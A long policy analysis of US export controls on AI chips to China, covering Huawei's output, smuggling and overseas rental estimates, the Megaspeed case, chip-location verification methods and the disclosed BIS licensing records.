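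Beijing can overrule these companies, so their eagerness to buy chips won't by itself make China dependent on Nvidia. But officials would not need to protect Chinese chipmakers if imports did not hurt them. Unlimited sales would probably slow China's chip industry, which is why Beijing does not permit them.

McGuire thinks Beijing's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That could also explain its reluctance over the H200, but holding out for a year is expensive when companies are paying such high prices. Beijing might have bought more if it had trusted Washington to keep selling, but there is no way to tell from the H200 episode.

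China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before the AI chip controls began. Its Made in China 2025 plan, launched in 2015, aimed to produce most of the country's chips domestically within a decade. American restrictions then made the goal more urgent. Washington cut off Huawei in 2019, and in 2023 the company released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, according to Brookings. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes China's response to the controls as a "whole-of-nation effort". Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims for over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Selling H200s is unlikely to make the government abandon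 a goal it has pursued for more than a decade.

### How many chips Huawei ships

The market research firm IDC counts AI chips shipped in China. Its 2025 totals appear in HWSW and its 2026 figures in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. The figures for the second half of 2025 come from subtraction:

| Period | Huawei | Nvidia, in China |
|---|---|---|
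| First half of 2025 | Just over 300,000 | About 1.2 million |
| Second half of 2025 | About 500,000 | About 1 million |
| First half of 2026 | 572,000 | 678,000 |

Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 were almost 90% higher than a year earlier, but only about 12% higher than in the previous six months. Most of that growth came in late 2025, before Washington approved the H200. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments from a year earlier, so they gained customers as Nvidia's chips became scarce.

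Other accounts give Nvidia a much smaller share. Jensen Huang said in May that it was zero, and the research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90% of the high-end market this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted or whether it included smuggled chips. Huawei's Eric Xu has claimed that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). IDC's first-half count does not support his claim, though sales may have changed since.

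Huawei's chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100. The two Ascend 950 models planned for 2026 have lower total processing performance (TPP) than the 910C. But The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei has moved the launch of the Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. McGuire had expected the 960 to be Huawei's first chip to beat the H200, so Huawei may pass the H200 about nine months earlier than he thought.

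Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them together, which works only if it can make enough of them. It has installed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of Ascend 910C chips, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each super-node has the standard 384 chips, that is more than 384,000 chips in total.

### Yield and memory

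SMIC cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it prints its finest circuits in several passes with older ones. Each pass takes time and may introduce defects. A simple formula estimates the share of chips that come out working, called the yield:

Yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

On a chip of six square centimetres, a typical size for a large AI processor, a rate of 0.1 defects per square centimetre means that about 55% of the chips work. At 0.3 defects, about 17% do. Cutting the defect rate from 0.3 to 0.1 would therefore more than triple the number of working chips from the same factory. These rates are illustrative, since SMIC does not publish its own.

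An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is built in stacks of layers, and one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of eight layers has a 95% chance of working, only 66% of stacks will work. China's makers of ordinary memory are having a record year, but none produces high-bandwidth memory in volume (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year*). Huawei ships high-bandwidth memory under its own name but doesn't say who makes it.

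According to McGuire, SemiAnalysis expected the memory shortage to limit Huawei to 200,000 to 300,000 finished AI chips in 2025. IDC's figure was 812,000, which suggests that Huawei had more memory than SemiAnalysis believed or that IDC included simpler products.

The 2025 total may also be weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make. TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon inside a finished chip) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US rules. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* says Huawei obtained them through a shell company and puts the number at over 2 million. Each 910C contains two dies, so TSMC could have supplied all of the roughly 1.6 million dies needed for 812,000 chips.

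Huawei cannot use those old dies in the new Ascend 950, so that chip is a better test of what China can make. Early signs suggest a shortage. Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a lack of components, according to Inc. Russia. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that Huawei also admitted at its September conference that supply could not keep up with demand. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950 chips.

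### Checking the Council on Foreign Relations forecast

McGuire forecast in December 2025 that Huawei would produce computing power equal to 5% of Nvidia's total in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. He considered those numbers very aggressive, and his median forecast was half as high for each year.

For 2025, the aggressive assumption was almost exactly right, as IDC counted 812,000 chips. McGuire assumed that Nvidia made 4.5 million, of which 80% were Blackwells. Treating all of Huawei's chips as 910Cs, all the Blackwells as B200s and the rest of Nvidia's as H200s gives:

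Huawei: 812,000 × 12,000 = 9.7 billion TPP

Nvidia: (3.6 million × 36,000) + (900,000 × 15,832) = 144 billion TPP

Huawei's share would be 6.8%, or 5.5% if half the Blackwells were the faster B300s. It would be lower still if Huawei's shipments included any older Ascends. So his 5% was about right, although he had thought Huawei would probably make only half as many chips.

The aggressive assumption of 2 million Huawei chips in 2026 looks too high. To reach it, Huawei would have to ship more than 1.4 million in the second half, two and a half times as many as in the first. If it only matches the first half, McGuire's 4% scales down to about 2.3%. Nvidia has probably also grown faster than he assumed. He expected it to make 50% more chips in 2026, but its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October was 110% higher than a year earlier, partly because its chips were more expensive.

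It is too early to check the 2% projection for 2027. McGuire assumed Huawei would make only Ascend 950s that year. If it produces the 960DT in volume from early 2027, each of those chips will provide about twice as much compute as a 950.

The forecast covers only Huawei, which made about half of the 1.65 million AI chips that Chinese suppliers shipped in 2025. Huawei's small output relative to Nvidia's also doesn't show that the Chinese industry isn't growing, since Huawei can grow quickly and still fall further behind if Nvidia grows faster.

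### Why chipmaking machines matter more

Imports reduce Huawei's sales only if the remaining demand is less than Huawei can supply. Suppose Chinese companies want 3 million AI chips a year and Huawei can make 1.2 million. If they import 500,000 H200s, they still want 2.5 million more, and Huawei still sells everything it makes. Ignoring differences in quality, imports would have to exceed 1.8 million before Huawei lost any sales. But new chipmaking machines that raised its suppliers' capacity by half would give Huawei another 600,000 chips to sell.

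Chip imports can still slow Huawei in other ways. It could not easily have raised the 950DT's price by 60% if customers could have bought H200s instead, so it would have had less money to invest. Its customers would also have spent less effort making their software work with its chips. These effects are probably smaller than that of new machines, especially since the Chinese government can replace some of the lost money.

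Controls on chipmaking equipment are a major cause of the shortage. If China could buy the best machines, its factories might eventually make more chips than its companies wanted. Huawei would then need customers, and Nvidia's sales could hurt it badly. The claim that sales hold back Chinese chipmakers would therefore be stronger without equipment controls. ITIF considers these controls far more effective than chip bans at slowing China, though it expects China to get around some of them over time.

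The MATCH Act would tighten the equipment controls by limiting which machines companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell to China. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments. The act then directs the administration to apply US controls to foreign companies' sales, Eastland reports. An earlier version would have banned those companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current version would let them do so with American permission. By refusing permission, Washington could still reduce the output of factories China has already built.

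Banning sales of ASML's machines could also speed up substitution by sending customers to Chinese toolmakers, as a ban on Nvidia's chips may send them to Huawei. But the machines take longer to replace. Huawei could design a competitive processor within a few years of losing access to American suppliers, while no Chinese company has yet brought an extreme-ultraviolet machine into commercial use. The act would slow China most before its toolmakers catch up, but it would also give them a captive market in the meantime.

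### The satellite precedent

After a 1998 law put American satellites under weapons-export rules, the French-Italian manufacturer Thales Alenia Space began selling satellites it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and launched several of them on Chinese rockets.

The American industry's share of world satellite-manufacturing revenue fell from more than 60% in the late 1990s to about 40% in the following decade. In a 2007 survey by the US Air Force and the Commerce Department, space companies blamed the export rules for about $600 million a year in lost foreign sales. But the companies had an interest in blaming the rules, and the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s also reduced demand. Foreign manufacturers also had trouble doing without American parts. In 2013, some of the supposedly American-free satellites were found to contain controlled components from a US supplier,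 and Thales Alenia gave up the product line.

The controls did not stop China, their main target, from building a satellite industry. Within a decade of the law, China had developed its own large communications satellite and sold versions to Nigeria and Venezuela. But it remained a small exporter compared with Europe and the United States, and most of the foreign business that American companies lost went to allies that could already build satellites.

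The precedent therefore applies mainly to the MATCH Act, which would give ASML and Tokyo Electron a reason to remove the American parts that bring their sales under US control. They could not do this quickly, since ASML makes light sources for its lithography machines in San Diego. A deal with the Dutch and Japanese governments would give the companies less reason to try, because their own countries' laws would then restrict the sales.

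### Computers for the Soviet bloc

From about 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies limited high-technology exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. It restricted computers by processing speed, much as the chip rules use TPP. The Soviet Union and its allies responded in the late 1960s with a joint project to build a family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360 (Davis and Goodman, *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers*, 1978). By copying the way IBM's machines worked, the bloc could use software written for them.

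The first of these computers appeared in 1972, about seven years after IBM began delivering the System/360 and two years after IBM announced its successor. The bloc produced them in large numbers but never caught up, partly because of the embargo. Soviet factories also had little competition, made unreliable components and answered to planners who rewarded quantity, so they might well have stayed behind without the embargo.

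The West sold the Soviet bloc some computers under licence, including a large IBM machine for the Soviet Kama truck factory in the 1970s. Moscow used such imports where its own computers were inadequate and continued to build its own. Beijing seems to be doing the same, using H200s for training while still making its own chips. Neither case shows what unlimited sales would have done, because CoCom never permitted them to the Soviet bloc and Beijing has not permitted them into China.

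The Soviet failure to catch up is weaker evidence about China, because Chinese chipmakers compete with one another, sell to some of the world's largest internet companies, and have factories full of legally purchased foreign machines. Their government has also kept funding the effort through several rounds of American restrictions and one American offer to sell.

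## Whether the controls can be enforced

While Beijing was holding back licensed H200s, Chinese companies were already using American chips that Washington had not approved for them. Smugglers brought some of them into China in breach of US law. Chinese companies rented others in foreign data centres, which most of the industry treated as legal until November 2026. Police and customs officers can pursue smugglers, but a government has to change the rules before it can stop a legal business.

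### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One starts outside China, with cases that prosecutors or journalists have described. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reduces this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undiscovered cases. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of all smuggling has come to light, though it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

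The second method estimates sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers openly look for customers. It multiplies the number of dealers by their average yearly sales. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and adds an allowance for chips imported without a dealer. The median estimate for the two years is 700,000 chips. Combining the two methods gives 660,000.

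| Smuggled compute, in H100-equivalents (90% range) | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The three estimates are not independent. The CNAS figure comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). ChinaTalk started from that figure, and Epoch AI took part of its dealer model from the same paper. Two cases also account for almost nine-tenths of the compute on Epoch AI's list. In one, prosecutors accuse three men linked to the American server maker Supermicro of a scheme involving $2.5 billion of servers. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has not been charged.

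Tighter controls can also increase smuggling, even when they reduce China's total supply of chips. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase in smuggling in 2025 to the April restriction on the H20, which left Chinese buyers with fewer legal options.

### Renting abroad

Singh reports an Institute for Progress projection that rented chips will supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. According to ServerNews, the institute projects that rented compute would rise over that year from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million, while China's total, including smuggled chips, would rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million, making the shares about 22% and 32%. The institute made this projection before the November 2026 rule on rented compute, so the 2027 figures describe what might have happened without the rule.

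Other estimates vary widely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the figure between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is an estimate of how much Chinese companies could be using of the cloud capacity that American laboratories don't rent. The lower bound relies on reported deals, and the author considers it much closer to the truth.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented share at about a fifth in November 2026, down from more than a third in its April estimate. The newer model implies a much larger Chinese total, so the lower share does not mean that Chinese companies are renting less. Rented chips matter more for training than their share suggests, because they usually sit in large clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips, at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, make up a third of the Chinese compute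 that could train the most advanced models.

Rental should be easier to police than smuggling because it is concentrated at a few sites, which are far easier to inspect than a hundred dealers. Of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, 94% is in three data-centre complexes in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The November rule, or at least the pressure that led to it, has already had some effect on big tenants. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November after US officials raised concerns.

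### Whether renting was already illegal

BIS now reads its October 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China as covering any data centre where such a company uses more than half of the compute. This reading is fairly natural when an operator fills a building with chips for a single Chinese tenant, since anyone asked whom the chips were for would probably name the tenant.

But BIS made several statements in the meantime that suggested the opposite. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. That warning would have been odd if such supplies already needed a licence whatever their purpose. On 31 May 2026 BIS reaffirmed the headquarters rule but told genuine data-centre operators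 that they could keep using their chips if they otherwise followed the regulations, according to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing*.

Specialists read the rules as permitting rental too. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that Chinese use of foreign cloud compute was generally allowed. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, said that as of July the regulations did not directly cover cloud access.

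A prosecutor who charged an operator over rentals in 2024 would have to explain all this to a judge. BIS has a much better chance of enforcing the rule against rentals that continue after the 17 February 2027 deadline, since operators can no longer claim they didn't know. BIS has also urged companies to report their own past violations, which would help, but a company that believes it broke no law has little reason to report anything.

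### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as a spinoff of a Chinese games company and became a large buyer of Nvidia chips, renting many of them to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. A Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI found that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia's own count of the company's equipment was only about 86,000.

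US investigators are examining whether Megaspeed smuggled chips into China. The gap of 50,000 chips is suspicious, but some of them could have been in storage or on their way to a data centre, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to DTL's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

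In August 2025 Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, contacted the Commerce investigators after they had declined to meet him. He said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had led him to believe that Nvidia could speak with them. The Justice Department later asked the agents to pause their work, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), which relies on New York Times reporting. The Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. This sequence does not prove that Teter caused the transfer, and the Justice Department normally handles criminal cases. Commerce says its staff followed procedure.

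Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List during this time, so the only ban on the company was Nvidia's own. Chris McGuire says Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025, and asks whether Nvidia's ban covered its subsidiaries. The Bloomberg import figures run to November 2025, which is consistent with his claim, but they don't show how many chips arrived after June. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted the company listed for months, but that "Commerce has the pen". MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delay despite repeated security warnings.

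BIS finally listed Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, along with six other companies in Southeast Asia, including its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix and a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denies diverting any chips. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS cited a significant risk that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. This is a lower standard than proof of diversion.

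McGuire then argued that the listing would do almost nothing because BIS had left out a designation called Footnote 4, which extends a listing to foreign goods made with American technology. Nvidia's chips are such goods, since TSMC makes them in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate rule already extends US controls to the most advanced chips wherever they are made. Under the listing, officials now review Megaspeed's applications with a presumption of denial. McGuire's objection therefore applies mainly to weaker chips.

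Two people familiar with the case told reporters that Singapore's authorities held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while seeking American help to trace server shipments, and that the US government cooperated little.

### What BIS has to work with

BIS had about 600 employees in 2024 to handle every kind of controlled export, from chemicals to aircraft parts. One export control officer in Singapore covered most of Southeast Asia. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough for it to carry out all its duties. They also describe the bureau's technology as outdated.

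The bureau also expects about a hundred extra licence applications a year from the January rule on H200 sales and another hundred from the November rule on renting. ChinaTalk reports that the bureau's processing times had already risen steeply.

By November 2026 the US government had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) reports that one of these, Operation Gatekeeper, involved at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s, and that a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty. The Justice Department announced the case on the day President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The Commerce Department says its penalties across all export cases have risen 18-fold since the Biden administration, but gives no amounts.

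When most smuggling goes undetected, penalties must be large to deter it. Suppose a smuggler buys $100 million of chips and resells them for $150 million. If the authorities catch one scheme in four, the average fine must exceed $200 million before smuggling loses money. The real chance of punishment is probably lower than one in four, because Epoch AI's figure includes cases that journalists uncovered and nobody prosecuted. Prison sentences add to the deterrent, but only for people whom American police can arrest.

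### Ten ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald look for checks that could be running within about a year. Since BIS cannot do everything itself, they would give much of the work to exporters and to private auditors whom BIS would accredit. No such accreditation exists yet, and auditors would also need protection from the pressure of being paid by the companies they check.

| Question | Check | Rating | What it can miss |
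|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | Tracing export documents | Low | Forged papers; later resale |
| | Visiting the data centre | High | Chips at other sites; staged equipment |
| | Watching it through fixed cameras | Medium | Faked footage |
| | Directing staff on a live video tour | Medium | Faked footage; anything off camera |
| | Recalling randomly chosen chips | High | Small losses; swapped identities |
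| | Measuring network delay | High | Chips in transit, in storage or switched off |
| Who uses it? | Checking customers' backgrounds | Medium | Hidden owners; changes after the sale |
| | Auditing those background checks | Medium | Customers the exporter does not report |
| What for? | Comparing the stated use with the customer's business | Low | Front companies with a plausible business |
| | Auditing how much compute each customer rents | Medium | Work spread across several providers |

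Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgment and did not test the checks in practice. The Supermicro case gives reason for caution about the high rating for visits, because prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China. A visit can confirm which chips are in a data centre, but it cannot find chips held elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq, where checks on facilities failed to reveal a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s.

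A random recall avoids this problem. BIS would keep a register of every exported chip, pick some serial numbers at random, and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. The burden on honest owners would be small, since data centres already replace about nine in every 2,000 such chips each year because of faults.

A small sample is enough to find a large loss. If an owner had 136,000 chips on the register but could produce only 86,000, a recall of ten would include at least one missing chip 99% of the time:

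1 − (86,000 ÷ 136,000)^10 = 0.99

If only 1% of the chips were missing, a sample of ten would detect the loss about one time in ten, and BIS would have to recall about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of detecting it. The method therefore suits cases on the scale of the Megaspeed allegations but would do little to catch a buyer who resells a handful of chips.

### Inferring location from delay

The cheapest continuous check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key built into the hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the time taken limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

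Maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds from a chip that is supposed to be in Johor, the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server and cannot be in mainland China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply, however good the connection.

The check can show that a chip is near the server, but not that it is far away. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from Johor over a congested line. A rule based on the check should therefore require owners to prove that their chips are where they should be, and treat repeated failure as grounds for a visit. Owners would then gain nothing by deliberately slowing replies. Unusually fast private connections could make a chip seem nearer than it is, within the limit set by physics, and anyone who took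 control of the reference servers could falsify the results.

Avellar and Grunewald cite figures that put the cost of developing the software at less than $1 million and the cost of running the servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The highest annual cost is only 0.5% of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. But the check starts only after the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it would reveal a theft in transit only when the chips failed to appear.

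### Who uses the chip and for what

None of the location checks can detect when a company in Beijing is remotely using a chip in Johor. Exporters already collect customers' names, addresses and financial statements. Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters also use commercial databases of company records to trace the owners of risky customers. This works before a sale but does not show what the buyer does later, and it depends on the quality of the records.

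Checking how chips are used is harder still. Cloud companies know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because they bill for them. Ansari rates this as a form of monitoring governments could use today. Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. It did so with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but the customers in those tests were not trying to hide anything. Knowing that a job is training also doesn't reveal whether the model will write advertisements or plan air strikes.

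The November rule depends on this weakest kind of check, because it exempts compute that serves only commercial recommender systems. McGuire said that a broad reading would make the exemption "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through." DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes this customer is ByteDance. A video company needs recommender systems and also trains large models. If BIS accepted the customer's word about which chips do which job, much of the rented compute in Johor could escape the rule.

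### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers have since circulated some of its provisions as possible additions to the defence bill. The act would require techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law and does not name a technology, so it would allow the delay method.

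The chip industry's main objection is about security and trust. In August 2025 Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued that putting backdoors or kill switches in chips would give hackers a way in and damage confidence in American technology. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to ask whether the H20 contained such features. Customers outside China may share this worry, since few data-centre owners want a foreign government able to monitor or disable their equipment.

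The objection is strong against a switch that turns chips off, but weaker against a check that only measures how long a chip takes to reply. Nvidia has built software for such a check, which customers can choose to install. It uses communication delays with Nvidia's own servers and is due to appear first on Blackwell chips. In November 2026, as Jensen Huang prepared to testify to Congress, the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of their chips, according to Lau and colleagues. This makes it hard to argue that the method doesn't work, though Nvidia can still reasonably object to a law that applies it to every customer.

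Smugglers, the buyers who matter most, will not install a voluntary system. A compulsory one would at least reveal which chips had stopped responding. Neither would recover the hundreds of thousands of chips that are probably already in China.

### How much leakage a control can bear

The effect of a control depends on how much compute leaks compared with how much China would otherwise have bought:

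Share denied = 1 − leaked compute ÷ compute China would have bought freely

Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by the end of 2025, which gives a rough idea of demand. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025, about a quarter of that number. Smuggling alone would therefore have left about three-quarters of the demand unmet, or only about a third at the top of Epoch AI's range. The true unmet shares are probably somewhat higher, because Chinese companies would have ordered more if they could have bought Blackwells.

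Renting was a bigger threat to the controls. The Institute for Progress expected rented compute to grow by 1.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027. That growth and smuggling at the 2025 rate would together have exceeded the whole H200 order. Washington could have blocked every sale to China and still had little effect on how much American compute Chinese companies could use.

Controls make chips more expensive even when smugglers get around them. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so $1 billion buys only $500 million to $670 million worth of chips at that price. Smuggled chips also tend to come in small batches. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, while ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 as useful for frontier training. Smuggling could still supply enough chips for such training,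 since the alleged Supermicro scheme involved about 80,000 and Moonshot may have needed only 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells to train Kimi K3.

In ChinaTalk's model, the November rule loses value gradually as more rentals escape it. By the end of 2028, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops sets China's frontier compute back by a little more than a month. Stopping 30% would gain the United States over three months, and stopping 80% over eight. The quality of Chinese models would probably be delayed less, because developers can also learn from other companies' models. Much of the rule's burden, such as paperwork and friction with host countries, stays the same however many rentals escape it. Someone who thinks only a six-month delay would justify that burden would therefore need the rule to stop somewhat more than half of the rentals.

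There are early signs that the rule matters to Chinese developers. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas compute. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is also late, and a source said the rule could push its release into 2027. But Zhipu had planned to release the model in November, and the rule took effect only on the 19th, so the original delay probably had other causes. Both predictions also come from anonymous sources, who may want Washington or Beijing to change course.

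How much leakage is tolerable also depends on the purpose of the control. A few hundred diverted chips would hardly affect America's overall lead, but they could be enough for an army to run a model that has already been trained.

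## Whether chips sold to Chinese companies can be kept from military use

A smuggler who sells a few hundred restricted chips to a Chinese army laboratory plainly breaks US law. Officials have a harder job when Nvidia applies to sell 75,000 chips to Tencent, because they must judge how much the sale would help China's armed forces.

Congress set the standard for export controls in the Export Control Reform Act. According to the US Code's *Statement of policy* (2019), the government should restrict exports that "would make a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country" and so harm American security. Under the same policy, officials should use controls only as far as necessary, and only after fully considering the effect on the US economy.

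In a December 2025 letter, two senior Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, applied this test to the H200. They argued that licences would be "deeply at odds" with the law, since the Justice Department had recently described such chips as "integral to modern military applications". They didn't mention the economic half of the test, which gives the administration some room to disagree.

The same H200 chip can rank products for a shopping site and search satellite images for ships on the same day. This makes its contribution to military power harder to judge than that of a part with one obvious use, such as a missile's guidance unit. The chip's contribution depends on who uses it, what they use it for, how many they have, and what they would have used instead. Officials also review licences one application at a time, so each sale may look insignificant even if the total is large.

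### The licensing records

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing information that BIS normally keeps confidential (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026). According to a BIS summary dated 11 May, companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 AI chips to China since December 2025, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them in 21 applications (J News Network, *House panel releases records*, 2026). The approved chips were all Nvidia H200s or AMD MI325Xs, and BIS had marked the licences "Approved, not shipped".

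The committee drew attention to four buyers, all of them now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies:

| Buyer | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list since |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 | June 2026 |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | – |

Half of Tencent's chips came from Nvidia and half from AMD, according to RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026). The reported limit of 75,000 chips per customer therefore seems to apply to each chipmaker separately, so a large buyer could get twice that number by buying from both.

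Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba had sought about 950,000 chips, and that Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for. But J News Network found a December 2025 application in which Nvidia sought 445,000 H200s for Tencent alone. Both accounts could be right if Nvidia later replaced that request with a smaller one. Either way, BIS approved as many Nvidia chips for Tencent, which was already on the Pentagon's list, as for Alibaba, which was not. Officials seem to have worried more about how many chips each company got than about its military ties.

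### What the Pentagon's list means

Section 1260H of the defence act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to list "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The Department of Defense (2026) published the latest list in June. It has 188 companies, up from about 130, according to Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist*.

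The legal grounds for putting a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies are much broader than making weapons. Mint reports that the Pentagon listed Alibaba, Baidu and BYD because of their affiliation with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the country's technology companies. The Pentagon argues that this affiliation helps China's defence industry even if a company has no direct relationship with the armed forces. It also points to "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of making private companies cooperate with the military. This reasoning could cover almost any big Chinese technology company, so being listed is weak evidence that the army will use chips sold to that company.

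The list also has little legal force over chip sales and does not stop Nvidia from selling to the companies on it. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has generally been unable to sign contracts with those companies, though Cleary Gottlieb expects little immediate effect (*Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms*, 2026). Holland & Knight (2026) warn of indirect risks, including that a listed company may come under the separate export rules on "military end users". Those rules cover the armed forces and anyone whose work is intended to support military uses, but officials would have to show that a particular company fits this description.

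McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The four buyers' share was 31%, but only Tencent, with 17%, was on the list when BIS approved the sales. In February, the Pentagon had published a version naming the other three and withdrawn it within minutes, so BIS could have known what the Pentagon thought of them.

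Beijing calls the list discriminatory, and some companies on it have threatened legal action, according to The National's *Chinese tech giants push back against US military designations* (2026). Tencent has been trying to get off the list since 2025, Fortune (2026) reports. Nvidia responded to the committee's disclosure by saying the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", and AMD said it complies with the law. The Commerce Department replied that its licensing follows the January 2026 rule and its security requirements. This reply doesn't explain why officials concluded that Tencent met those requirements.

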